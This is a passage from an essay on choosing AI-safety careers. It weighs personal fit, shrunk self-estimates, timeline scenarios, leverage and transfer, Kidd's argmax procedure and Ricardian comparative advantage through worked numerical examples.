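| Output in low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.2 | 1.4 |

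Outcomes for start-up founders are even more extreme. About three-quarters of founders end up with nothing. Among companies backed by the investor Y Combinator, about 1% of founders hold more than 80% of the equity.

Daniel and Todd also reported that the top 1% of workers in medium-complexity jobs produce 3.7% of all output, close to the 4.0% of papers written by the top 1% of scientists. They took this as a sign that thin-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions can be hard to tell apart in practice. But the 3.7% looks like a mistake. If output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 32% of the mean, the top 1% produce on average about 1.85 times as much as the typical worker. Their share should then be about 1.9%, which means science differs from ordinary work more than the comparison implies.

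In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd wrote that in fields like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could raise expected output several times over, so even a small gain in fit could justify switching paths. His own review supports a smaller increase, though still a large one for a small change in rank. A scientist at the 80th percentile for career citations has 2.1 times the median and one at the 90th has 3.1 times, a gain of about 50%. On the same curve, a scientist at the 95th percentile has about twice as many citations as one at the 80th.

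None of these studies measured AI safety workers, so applying the numbers to them requires reasoning from the kind of work they do. According to Todd's summary, tails tend to be heavy when work is complex and one product can reach any number of users, or when success depends on several abilities multiplied together. They tend to be thin when the parts of a job are added together.

Small differences in reliability can also lead to large differences in results when a task has many steps that all have to go right. Suppose a security engineer has to close ten routes into an AI company's network, and a thief needs only one open route. An engineer who closes each route with 90% reliability secures the whole network 35% of the time. One with 95% reliability does so 60% of the time, about 1.7 times as often.

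Fit matters most where excellent work is many times better than good work. This seems likely to be true of technical research and of drafting model laws that many legislatures copy, but probably not of reviewing routine compliance reports.

### How much of the difference is predictable

People choosing a career need to know how much expected results differ from person to person, before luck plays a part. A heavy tail in actual results doesn't show how large those differences are, because luck alone can produce one, as in a lottery.

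The best evidence comes from science. Daniel and Todd relied on a 2016 study by Sinatra and colleagues of 2,887 physicists with long publishing careers. Sinatra and colleagues modelled the citations a paper receives as an ability factor multiplied by a luck factor. Ability differs between scientists but stays constant through each career, while luck varies randomly from paper to paper. Luck explains most of the variation between single papers, but it largely averages out over a whole career, leaving ability as the main reason some scientists collect far more citations than others.

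The ability factor varies much less than career citations do. A physicist at the 99th percentile for ability has 2.9 times the median ability, while one at the 99th percentile for career citations has 7.5 times the median number. The difference comes from luck and how many papers people write. Citations also measure scientific value imperfectly, because researchers tend to cite whatever others already cite.

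Estimating the ability factor also takes time. Daniel and Todd thought it was possible for scientists at least about 15 years into their careers. The 24-year-old graduate has no such record, but early signs of ability can still be informative. Among competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later on. If the effect compounds, ten extra points would be associated with about 55% more citations.

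After their review, Daniel and Todd were slightly less confident that predicted performance often has a very heavy tail. They still guessed that it does in many complex jobs whose output has no natural ceiling, but called this debatable.

Most jobs leave no citation record, so psychologists have tested how well employers' selection methods predict performance. A method's validity is the correlation between people's results on it and their later performance, where 0 means the method is useless and 1 means it is perfect. Schmidt and Hunter published the standard list of validities in 1998, but *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that many of them were too high.

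The problem was that earlier researchers had applied a large statistical correction to all studies. Employers can compare test scores with performance only for the people they hired. If they hired the highest scorers, the remaining scores are bunched together and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore scale it up, by 67% if the employer hired the top half of applicants on the test alone. But in about 80% of studies, researchers gave the test to existing employees whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Their scores were hardly bunched, so the right correction was usually below 10%.

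*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new figures side by side. The last column of the table shows the extra output expected from a professional who scores one standard deviation above average. It uses Schmidt and Hunter's formula, which multiplies validity by the spread of output (here 48%) and by the person's score.

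| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Expected extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 20% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 19% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 16% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 15% |
| Interests | 0.10 | 0.24 | 12% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 9% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 3% |

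A newer estimate lowers the figure for mental ability to 0.23. Critics say the revision depends on too many subjective decisions, particularly the decision to leave many studies uncorrected. Even on the older figures, no single method reaches 0.6. Combining methods helps, and when Sackett and colleagues tried combinations of five common methods, the validity averaged across the combinations was 0.47, not far below the 0.51 from the old figures.

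Validity also varies a lot between workplaces. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but in about one workplace in ten it is below 0.18. An applicant who does badly in one interview has therefore learned only a little about their fit.

### Why a self-estimate needs shrinking

A person's guess about their own fit is like any other selection method, and probably not one of the best, so it should be adjusted towards the average. The less reliable such guesses are, the larger the adjustment should be.

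Suppose the lawyer thinks she would be two standard deviations above the average applicant at drafting AI legislation and one below average at technical safety research. If her estimates are right and one standard deviation is 48% of average output in both jobs, she would produce 1.96 times the average in law and 0.52 times the average in research. Her output relative to the average would be 3.8 times as high in law as in research, which seems to strongly favor law.

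Now assume that guesses like hers have a validity of 0.3. That figure is only an illustration, about equal to the validity of a mental ability test. Her expected output is then

1 + 0.3 × 0.48 × (her self-estimate in standard deviations)

which comes to 1.29 in law and 0.86 in research. Her advantage in law shrinks from 3.8 to 1.5. It still overturns the 25% lead in the first example, but it no longer comes close to overturning the lead of 3.3.

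The adjustment is needed because a high self-rating can be mistaken. Suppose a hundred people all rate themselves two standard deviations above average. Some are right, but others have kind managers, have compared themselves with weak colleagues, or once had a lucky success. If these ratings have a validity of 0.3, the group's mean will be only 0.6 standard deviations above average, and a member with no further evidence should expect to do about that well.

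Better evidence justifies less shrinking. If the lawyer had drafted similar laws before and independent experts had praised them, a validity of 0.5 might be reasonable for her guess about law. Her expected output there would rise to 1.48, and her advantage over research to about 1.7. The adjustment applies to her guess about how good she would be after training, not to plain facts about her current skills. If she can't program, she should not assume that she would start at nearly the level of the average applicant for a research job.

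People who compare many careers are especially likely to overestimate their fit with the one they rank highest, because overestimating an option moves it up the list. A graduate who considers ten roles and picks the one that looks best should expect to be somewhat disappointed by it, even if it is still the right choice.

### What advisers recommend

In his 2023 career advice, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, advised people to choose among AI safety roles mainly by what they are really good at and really enjoy. He thought the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one far outweighs the other differences in impact between most pairs of those roles, which ranged from research and engineering to operations and politics.

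This is a bold claim given the evidence from ordinary jobs. If professional output followed a bell curve, someone at the 99th percentile would produce only about 2.1 times the average. Ngo's claim holds if the two roles are within a factor of two in importance, or if the work has much heavier tails than most professional work. He thinks research has heavy tails, and that the theoretical side of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) has the heaviest. So his advice is strongest for people choosing between good research roles, and weaker for the lawyer, whose choice of scenario might change her impact threefold regardless of her fit.

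The evidence supports his method for discovering fit better than it supports introspection. He recommended trying concrete projects with quick feedback and watching for frustration that everyone else seems to do a task badly or miss an obvious point. He argued that people rarely feel excellent because they treat their own ability as normal. A few leading researchers who read his draft said they had never felt this frustration, so its absence isn't proof of poor fit.

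Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, advised against rushing into an AI job that suits someone only moderately well. He thought people should, if necessary, stay outside the field, build skills and wait for a great fit. He also warned against treating the moment as a call to heroism, and recommended working at a sustainable pace.

People lose less by waiting for a better job when transformative AI is further away. In the same piece, Karnofsky described transformative AI as more likely than not this century, with a more than 10% chance of arriving within about 15 years. Greenblatt now gives even odds that AI research will be automated within five years. Someone who shares that forecast and waits three years for a better job might miss much of the period in which the job matters. Karnofsky's warning about mediocre work still applies, but on the shorter forecast a job has to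 be better by a wider margin to justify the wait.

A 2022 post on the EA Forum took the opposite approach, advising ambitious people early in their careers to list the things they might be very good at, rank them by value, and work down the list until they found one that suited them. It said they should rule out an option for poor fit only if they had good evidence. The post ranked technical AI safety research first, which then had only 100 to 200 full-time workers, and suggested that people try it for a few months.

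The argument depended on differences in importance between kinds of work. If technical research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, adding 0.01% to the world's supply of good research is worth more than adding 0.1% to the supply of good policy work. A person could therefore be far better suited to policy and still do more good in research. The author accepted some reasons to skip the trial, such as scoring below 700 in mathematics on the SAT, the American university entrance test, despite reasonable preparation. Another was a good chance of being exceptional at some other important job.

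In May 2023 the author added a note withdrawing the conclusion. Governance now seemed more tractable than before and technical research less so, so the author thought most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had outstanding research talent or a very strong fit for something else. The author still defended starting with the most important work and letting personal fit change that choice only for good reason.

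The reversal is still awkward for the method. A young lawyer who followed the post in 2022 might have spent months testing herself on machine learning, then heard from its author the next year that governance was the better bet, though her aptitude for law had not changed. The ranking of the two fields was also a noisy estimate, and she should have shrunk it as much as her estimate of her own talents. Cutting a fit advantage from 3.8 to 1.5 while accepting a leverage advantage of 3.3 at face value corrects only one side of the comparison.

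### If most skills can be learned

A person's present abilities may be a poor guide to their fit if they can acquire new ones. Sackett and colleagues noted that several of the best predictors of performance, including job knowledge and work samples, measure things people can improve through study and practice. Years of experience predict very little about performance, which suggests that veterans are not always far ahead of newer colleagues.

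AI safety may also be easier to enter than it looks. Ngo wrote that people from physics and mathematics overestimate how much theory they need. He said first-year university mathematics is enough to start deep learning research, and that coding skill matters much more. On governance, he thought someone with no background could plausibly write something within six months that advances knowledge of a narrow topic. This is encouraging for a lawyer willing to become the expert on one neglected question.

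But learning brings people to competence more reliably than to excellence. In the model of physicists' careers, each scientist's ability factor stayed the same throughout their career, so experience did not raise the citations they could expect from each paper. Later research found bursts of unusually good work, but they came at random points in a career. People also learn at different speeds. Schmidt and Hunter considered general mental ability the best available predictor of how much people learn on the job, so how well someone can retrain also depends partly on fit.

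The objection is therefore strongest for jobs where competent work is nearly as valuable as brilliant work. An AI company that needs fifty reliable people to watch for break-ins can train many of them, and their natural talent matters less than whether they finish training in time. The objection is much weaker in research where a handful of people produce most of the value. Places with good mentors are scarce in such research, as Ngo pointed out, so a newcomer who takes one may displace someone who would have learned faster.

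### Fit as an excuse

People can also use fit to justify what they already wanted to do. The 2022 post suggested that people early in their careers saw brilliant technical researchers around them, concluded that they must be better suited to policy or philosophy, and built an identity around that conclusion. Sometimes the supposed gap in ability was only a lack of concepts and vocabulary that they might have learned in a couple of weeks. The author suspected that status and self-esteem were behind many of these decisions.

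Enjoyment is only modest evidence of ability, so it isn't enough to judge fit. Someone who loves constitutional law, for example, is slightly more likely than average to be good at it. In the 2022 figures, the match between people's interests and their jobs had an average correlation of 0.24 with job performance, and the correlation varied so much that in some settings the match didn't predict performance.

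The bias can also run the other way. Technical research has high status among people worried about AI, and a person may abandon a career that suits them because staying in it feels unserious. Ignoring fit would not correct either mistake. It is better to hold the comfortable and uncomfortable options to the same standard of evidence, and to prefer evidence from other people or from finished work. A trial of a few months, like the one the post recommended, can provide some of that evidence.

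The lawyer's ten years of cases are good evidence that she is strong at product-liability law, but weaker evidence that she would be good at writing AI legislation, which is a different job. If she has spent only a weekend on machine learning and found it miserable, she has almost no evidence about how good a researcher she could become.

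## How can fit, probability and leverage be weighed together?

The lawyer's record suggests that she would be better at legal work than at research, but research may have more leverage because it is more useful in a fast scenario. To choose, she has to compare both jobs on one scale.

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* supplies part of that scale with a formula in which a person's total impact in a job is the job's average impact multiplied by their fit. A fit of 2 means they would be twice as productive as the average person likely to take the job.

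The rule does not explain how to find a job's average impact when nobody knows which scenario will arrive. For that, she has to add up what the job would achieve in each scenario:

value of a job = sum over scenarios of (probability × scenario leverage × fit × transfer)

Transfer measures how useful a person's work would be in a given scenario compared with equally skilled work aimed at that scenario. It is 1 in the scenario for which the person chose the job, and usually between 0 and 1 in any other. If the lawyer's drafting has a transfer of 0.2 to the fast scenario, it would help a fifth as much there as equally skilled work aimed at that scenario.

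With no transfer at all, each job is worth something in only one scenario, and the comparison reduces to a break-even rule. The job suited to the more probable scenario is better if

(fit for that job ÷ fit for the high-leverage job) > (H ÷ P)

where H is probability × leverage for the high-leverage scenario and P is probability × leverage for the probable one. In the lawyer's first calculation, H was 1 and P was 0.8, which is why she had to be more than 25% better at preparing for the slow scenario.

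### The lawyer's calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. The lawyer gives the fast scenario a 30% chance and the slow one 70%. She would be half as productive as the average worker in alignment research and twice as productive as the average worker in law. The slow scenario has a leverage of 1.

| Leverage of the fast scenario | Alignment research | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.7 × 1 × 2 = 1.4 |
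| 10 | 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.7 × 1 × 2 = 1.4 |

Law is clearly the better choice for her at a leverage of 3, and research is slightly better at 10. Her fit is four times as high in law as in research, so the two break even when H ÷ P equals 4, at a leverage of about 9.3. Nobody can estimate leverage precisely enough to tell 9 from 10. Estimates of one of the inputs by Cotton-Barratt's colleagues differed more than twentyfold.

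The fit figures are just as fragile. A ratio of 4 is close to the lawyer's raw guess about herself (3.8), which fell to 1.5 after shrinking. Correcting the ratio from 4 to 1.5 lowers the break-even leverage, above which research wins, from 9.3 to 3.5. That change matters more than most arguments she could have about timelines.

Ord was more hopeful about slow work. He guessed that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. His reason was that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. This claim about fit ratios holds better for people whose advantage has survived some outside test than for people who only feel strongly that they have one.

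The lawyer can also test her figures against published ones. Suppose both jobs are meant to prevent an AI takeover, and she measured leverage by how much takeover risk an average worker removes. On Forethought's figures, a future without a takeover is worth 1.29 to 1.54 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. If her slow scenario means 2035, the value of law rises from 1.4 to between 1.8 and 2.2, compared with 1.5 for research. If it means 2045, MacAskill's figures leave law at about 1.4, and Taylor's figures, with their multiplication corrected, lower it to about 1.0. "Slow" could mean either date, so she has to decide which she means before she fills in the formula.

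The formula also assumes that she adds one worker to the field. If she takes a post that an average applicant would have filled, her direct contribution is her fit minus 1, or 1 in law and −0.5 in research. On these figures, she would make a research team worse by replacing an average researcher. She could still help by creating a post that would not otherwise exist, or by working on a question nobody else had picked up.

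### Why small transfers can decide the matter

Each job would probably be of some use in the other scenario. Suppose alignment research keeps 30% of its value if AI arrives slowly. That adds 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, which brings research to about 1.6 at a leverage of 10 and leaves law about 0.2 behind. Legal work would add 0.3 × 10 × 2 = 6 if it kept all its value in the fast scenario, so it needs to keep only about 3.4% to catch up.

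The required transfer is so small because any value that carries over to the fast scenario is multiplied by 10 for leverage and by 2 for the lawyer's fit. High leverage is usually an argument for leaving law, but it also raises the value of legal work that would still help if AI arrived quickly.

The lawyer cannot assume a transfer of 3.4%. Transfer is measured on the fast scenario's scale, where work is worth ten times as much, so 3.4% means that she would achieve 0.034 × 10 × 2 = 0.68 units if AI arrived fast, against 2 units if it arrived slowly. She therefore has to believe that her legal work would do about a third as much good in a fast scenario as in a slow one. If her rules come into force after the decisions that mattered, the true transfer may be close to zero.

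With transfer in both directions, the break-even rule becomes

(fit in law ÷ fit in research) > (H + r × P) ÷ (P + l × H)

where r is the transfer of research to the slow scenario and l is the transfer of law to the fast one. The table changes one input at a time and shows how much of law's value would have to transfer for law to win.

| Change to the example | Transfer law needs |
|---|---|
| None (leverage 10, fast scenario 30%, fit ratio 4, research transfers 30%) | 3.4% |
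| Research transfers fully to the slow scenario | 7.5% |
| Leverage of the fast scenario is 20 | 14% |
| Fast scenario has a 50% chance | 16% |
| Fast scenario has a 20% chance | None |
| Fit ratio is 1.5 | 48% |

In this example, how well research transfers to the slow scenario hardly matters, because an extra worker changes less there. This weakens one of Greenblatt's arguments for focusing on short timelines. He expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and thinks transfer in the other direction tends to be worse in practice. He may well be right, but complete transfer from research to the slow scenario is worth 0.35 here, and law gains as much from a transfer of only 6%. Greenblatt's point counts for more if someone is equally good at both jobs, because law would then need a transfer of about 23% to match complete transfer from research.

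The last row shows that fit matters a great deal, and there is a limit to how far leverage can offset it. As the leverage of the fast scenario rises, both jobs get nearly all their value from that scenario, where research is worth 0.5 per unit of leverage and law is worth 2 × l. If more than a quarter of law's value transfers, law is therefore worth more than research at any leverage.

Work aimed at one scenario can help indirectly in another. Forethought pointed out that people who do direct work aimed at a short timeline also build a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI took longer.

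Ryan Kidd, however, argued that a research plan that would take humans decades might still pay off in a fast scenario. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a mentoring and training programme with some 446 alumni across AI safety organisations. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he suggested that AI systems could compress those decades of work into a short period, and that the further people have taken a plan by then, the easier it will be to hand over. This is a reasonable hope for technical research if the AI systems are trustworthy enough to do it, but a weaker one for legislation, because a legislature cannot speed up its work by holding many votes in parallel.

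### Kidd's procedure

Kidd had earlier proposed a simpler way to choose, in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. He had met many newcomers who came to believe in short timelines and a high chance of catastrophe, then dropped everything for research that would pay off only if AI came soon. Many of them lacked the experience to contribute much by then. He suggested that they do four things:

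1. Write down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe.
4. Work towards the plan with the highest impact after weighting by the probability of its date.

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value, and the "~" means "roughly". Kidd wrote the post in half an hour, after a few hours' thought.

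A major advantage of the procedure is that people can finish it in an afternoon. It also accounts for fit, because people estimate their own impact. But it credits each plan only for the date it was designed for, which sets every transfer to other dates to zero. Summing each plan's impact over all the dates can give a different answer.

Suppose the security engineer tries it with later dates, giving 2028 a 30% chance, 2033 40% and 2043 30%. The entries under the dates are invented figures for how much he would personally achieve, so they already include leverage and fit.

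| Plan | 2028 | 2033 | 2043 | Kidd's score | Sum over dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure one AI company's network | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Write security standards for the industry | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Found a university department of AI security | 0 | 3 | 9 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The company job scores slightly higher under Kidd's procedure, but the standards score much higher under the sum, because they would be somewhat useful whenever AI arrived and Kidd's score leaves out about half of their value. The two methods would agree if the engineer thought 2028 more than about 43% likely and kept the relative odds of the other dates the same. They also agree when each plan is nearly useless outside its own date.

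Kidd knew the strict version was too narrow. He suggested blending elements of the three plans, and noted that some research that is ready to start now is better than other research at preparing people for longer timelines. He presented a plan that is useful at every date mainly as an option for risk-averse people. The case for such plans is stronger in the engineer's table, where the standards have the highest expected impact, so he would prefer them even if he were not averse to risk.

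In the 2026 interview, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund that holds many theories of how to make AI safe. He took 2033 as a central estimate for AGI, cited a forecast of about a 20% chance by 2028, and advised people to give extra attention to the earlier dates because they are more dangerous. With hundreds of alumni, MATS can prepare for several dates at once, but the engineer has only one working week and can do so only by finding work that is useful across them.

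### What readers replied to Kidd

In several replies to Kidd's post, readers questioned the numbers people would use. One reader thought newcomers overestimate how many years they need before they can contribute. A few people had done useful research in their first year, although they generally had a background in AI, and several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. The same reader thought people could become experts in narrow subjects, such as information security or the governance of computing power, faster than they expect. If so, many newcomers are underrating their fit for early dates.

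Another reader thought researchers overlook what they could do outside research in a short timeline, such as governance or public outreach. The same applies to the lawyer, who compared law for the slow scenario with research for the fast one. A legal job aimed at the fast scenario would have a leverage of 10 and might suit her far better than research. Even with a fit of only 1, it would be worth 0.3 × 10 × 1 = 3, twice as much as either of the other options. She would have looked for that job if she had followed the second step of Kidd's procedure.

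The same reader observed that people's timelines kept getting shorter, and advised planning for them to shorten further. Kidd had already warned that someone who expects to revise a forecast in a known direction should revise it now. Not all timelines have shortened, either. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later since 2023, while Ege Erdil's has moved earlier, though he is a well-known sceptic of short timelines.

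Another suggestion was to compare policies, which include what to do if a date passes without AGI, instead of fixed plans. Suppose the security engineer joins the AI company now and moves to industry standards after 2028. He would still achieve 10 if AGI arrived in 2028. Having started late on standards, he might achieve 5 in 2033 instead of 7, and 4 in 2043 instead of 5. The policy's expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2, compared with 5.5 for starting on standards at once. So Kidd's procedure gave the right first job after all, but only because the engineer could switch later without losing much.

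One of the better objections was that a plan also affects how much a person learns. Someone who writes each plan as though its date were certain will see no value in work that would teach them about timelines, or about how well they would do in scenarios the plan excludes. Kidd advised people to revisit their plans often, but the reader pointed out that revisiting helps little if the current plan produces no new evidence. The formula also leaves out the value of learning. A three-month trial might score poorly on direct impact and still be the best next step if it could change a choice that will last ten years.

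Another commenter tried to use the 1/e rule to decide how long to explore. The rule comes from the mathematics of searching through options one at a time, and it recommends spending about 37% of the available time looking before committing. His answer depended almost entirely on when he started counting. If he counted only the 15 years he had left, he could explore for five or six. If he also counted his time as a software engineer as exploration, he had about three years of exploring left, and if he added his computer science degree, he had less than one.

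One reader also raised the effect on motivation. Suppose someone would have eight times as much impact in a long timeline but thinks a short one is seven times as likely. Preparing for the long timeline then has the higher expected impact, by 8 to 7, but the person spends years preparing for a future they don't expect. The reader thought this strain could do more harm than the plan did good. Preparing for the short timeline is reasonable in such a case, because a 14% lead is far smaller than the error in either number.

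Kidd asked people to consider what would happen if everyone followed his advice. One reader answered that if everyone did a doctorate, the field would produce less research in the meantime, though also less poor research, and the students' papers might attract more academics. Another warned against maximising the feeling of individual impact. The best plan may be to join a strong team, or explain why a line of research failed so that a hundred other groups can avoid it.

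### Mistakes in filling in the formula

The most common mistake is probably to treat the average worker's leverage as one's own. If the lawyer hears that the fast scenario has ten times the leverage, she may multiply 10 by 0.3, compare the result with 0.7, and conclude that research is more than four times as valuable as law. Once she includes her fit, research leads by only 1.5 to 1.4. Forethought avoids this mistake by asking how much a particular person or funder could reduce the risk on each timeline. Kidd's procedure also requires a personal estimate of this kind. Such an estimate already includes fit, so adding fit to the formula would count it twice.

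People who hear about several large scenarios should also be wary of choosing a plan just because it scores highest, since the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends combining each estimate with a prior estimate before choosing.

Neglectedness is easy to count twice. One reply to Kidd suggested that a researcher is more useful in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, the researcher is five times as valuable in the smaller field. If the lawyer has set the fast scenario's leverage at 5 because so few people are preparing for it, that figure already includes neglectedness. Multiplying it by five for joining a small field would raise it to 25, which is enough to move her from law to research at her original odds and fit.

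## When does comparative advantage change who should do what?

The formula ranks the lawyer's jobs on the assumption that nobody else will react to her choice. The top-ranked job is her single-player advantage. But if a colleague would take whichever job she doesn't, they should compare pairs of jobs, one for each of them, and the best pair may include a job that one of them would have ranked second. Economists call this comparative advantage and have studied it for two centuries.

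### Ricardo's cloth and wine

David Ricardo gave the classic example in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). England and Portugal trade a quantity of cloth for a quantity of wine. The table shows how many men each country would need to make each quantity in a year.

| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal needs less labour than England to make either cloth or wine, yet it gains by making only wine and importing its cloth. The reason is opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up by making one thing instead of another. A unit of cloth takes 100 men in England, who could have made 100 ÷ 120, or 0.83, units of wine instead. The same cloth would take 90 men in Portugal, who could have made 90 ÷ 80, or 1.13, units of wine. England therefore gives up less wine for its cloth. If each country makes one unit of each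 good for itself, England uses 220 men and Portugal 170. If England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine and they swap one unit for the other, England needs only 200 men and Portugal 160.

Historians disagree about what Ricardo meant by these numbers. Morales Meoqui (2023) argues that he used them only to show that labour does not determine relative values between countries as it does within one, and that later economists read the gains from trade into them. The arithmetic works whatever he intended. Ricardo also applied the idea to two workers in a footnote, where one man is 20% better than the other at making hats and 33% better at making shoes. He thought both would gain if the better man made only shoes and the other only hats.

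Suppose the weaker man can make 60 hats or 60 pairs of shoes in a season, and the stronger man can make 72 hats or 80 pairs. If each spends half his time on hats and half on shoes, together they make 66 hats and 70 pairs. If the weaker man makes only hats, and the stronger man spends a twelfth of his time on hats and the rest on shoes, they still make 66 hats but about 73 pairs.

*Beyond Ricardo* (Costinot and Vogel 2014) gives a general test for comparative advantage. England has a comparative advantage in cloth if its ratio of cloth productivity to wine productivity is higher than Portugal's, regardless of which country is more productive in either good.

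Ricardo's result also depends on capital and labour staying in their own countries. He thought that if English capital and labour could move to Portugal, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth there. Comparative advantage matters among people for a similar reason, since the best worker can't hold every post.

### How wages sort workers

In a labour market, nobody has to work out these ratios for everyone else. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, explains why, using a model that began with a 1951 paper by the economist A. D. Roy about people who choose between hunting and fishing. Each person compares what they would earn from each and picks the better-paid one. A person fishes if

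(fish they could catch ÷ rabbits they could catch) > (price of a rabbit ÷ price of a fish)

Suppose the best fisherman in a village can catch 50 fish or 40 rabbits a week, his neighbour can catch 30 fish or 15 rabbits, and a rabbit is worth 1.5 fish. The best fisherman earns the equivalent of 60 fish by hunting, so he hunts. His neighbour would earn only 22.5 by hunting, so he fishes. Although the best fisherman doesn't fish, the two men's combined catch is worth 90 fish, compared with 80 if both fished.

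Autor shows that the people who choose an occupation can be below average at it. This happens when the same people tend to be good at both jobs and ability varies much more in the other one. It can't happen in both occupations at once. So if AI policy staff turned out to be worse at policy than AI researchers would be, this alone would not show that anyone was in the wrong job. *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) adds that in Roy's original version, earnings end up more equal than if workers were assigned to occupations at random.

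Assignment models deal with posts that hold only one person each. Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, describes the version that Koopmans and Beckmann published in 1957. It starts with a table of what each worker would produce at each firm, and needs no separate measure of skill. The first step is to find the matching with the highest total output, and the second is to determine whether a market could sustain it without a planner. Shapley and Shubik studied a market in which each person buys or sells one indivisible item, such as a house. They proved that the prices that balance supply and demand correspond exactly to the outcomes that no group could improve on by trading among themselves. They also proved that solving the assignment problem gives these prices.

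Wages are a much weaker guide to who should do what among people who want to reduce the risks of AI. Most of those who would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe pay nothing for it, so a job's salary is a poor measure of how much good it would do. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* points out that if pay matched social value, people could take the job that paid most. Because it doesn't, they need other ways to find out what others can do and plan to do.

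Even good prices might not be enough to put people in the right posts when their work depends on who holds the other posts. Koopmans and Beckmann held that when shipping goods between factories costs money, rents cannot in general keep each factory at its best site. Hartwick (1973), in *Price Sustainability of Location Assignments*, found a counterexample and concluded that whether rents can do this depends largely on the pattern of links between factories. The same difficulty could arise in a team where a lawyer turns researchers' findings into draft rules, because her value depends on which researchers are there.

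### Carlie and Dave

80,000 Hours used two imaginary people to show when comparative advantage matters. The numbers are units of impact.

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If either job has room for both of them, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. Each can choose without considering the other's choice, so comparative advantage doesn't change who should do what.

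Now suppose a second person in either job adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is 8. If they swap, it is 6. Dave should therefore do research, although he is worse at it than Carlie and would have more impact in outreach if that job were open. He gives up 3 units by leaving outreach, while Carlie would give up 5.

A price could produce the same result. Suppose whoever took the outreach post had to pay 4 units for it. Carlie would still prefer outreach, because 7 − 4 is more than the 2 she could achieve in research. Dave would prefer research, because 4 − 4 is less than 1. Any price between 3 and 5 would work.

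80,000 Hours explained the result by saying that Dave is relatively less bad at research than Carlie. This is true in the sense that he gives up fewer units than she would by doing research instead of outreach, but it is false if we compare ratios. His research is worth 25% as much as his outreach, while hers is worth 29%, so Ricardo's test would put Carlie in research. When each post holds one person and their results add up, people should compare the amounts they would give up rather than the ratios.

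*The Assignment of Workers to Tasks, Wage Distribution, and Technical Change* (Dupuy, 2008) distinguishes models that sort workers by comparative advantage from models that sort them by scale of operations. In the second kind, the most able workers take the jobs where their ability can affect the most. Carlie's case partly resembles this, since outreach is worth more than research and her extra talent makes more difference there.

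The ratios matter again when the two jobs depend on each other. In an appendix, 80,000 Hours tried several ways of combining research and outreach into total value. The table applies these methods to the numbers above, where R is total research talent and O is total outreach talent.

| Total value | Carlie outreach, Dave research | Carlie research, Dave outreach | Both outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
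| R + O (no diminishing returns) | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| √R + √O (diminishing returns) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| R × O (each is useless without the other) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| R² + O² (increasing returns) | 50 | 20 | 121 |

The third row reverses the advice, so Carlie should do research. 80,000 Hours did not find this because its appendix scored Dave 3 for outreach instead of 4, which favours the original arrangement by 7 to 6. A small change in one person's ability can change which job each person should do, and the answer also depends on whether their work adds up or multiplies.

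The last row supports specialising as a group. Autor describes hospitals that get better at heart surgery the more they do, so it can make sense for one hospital to favour surgery and another drugs. An AI safety organisation that also gets better with practice might do best by preparing for one scenario and leaving the others to different organisations.

Another of 80,000 Hours' examples is about earning to give, or taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. It involves 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each Carlie can produce 3 units of direct work or donate $4, and each Dave can produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves donate, they can fund all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies donate instead, they can fund everyone else, but the total is only 60 units. The Daves should donate even though they earn less, because they give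 up half a unit of work for each dollar they donate, compared with three-quarters of a unit for the Carlies.

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a man named Matt were both considering whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be better at running it and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt earned to give. Todd might have had more impact by earning if he had been choosing alone.

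### When other people's choices matter

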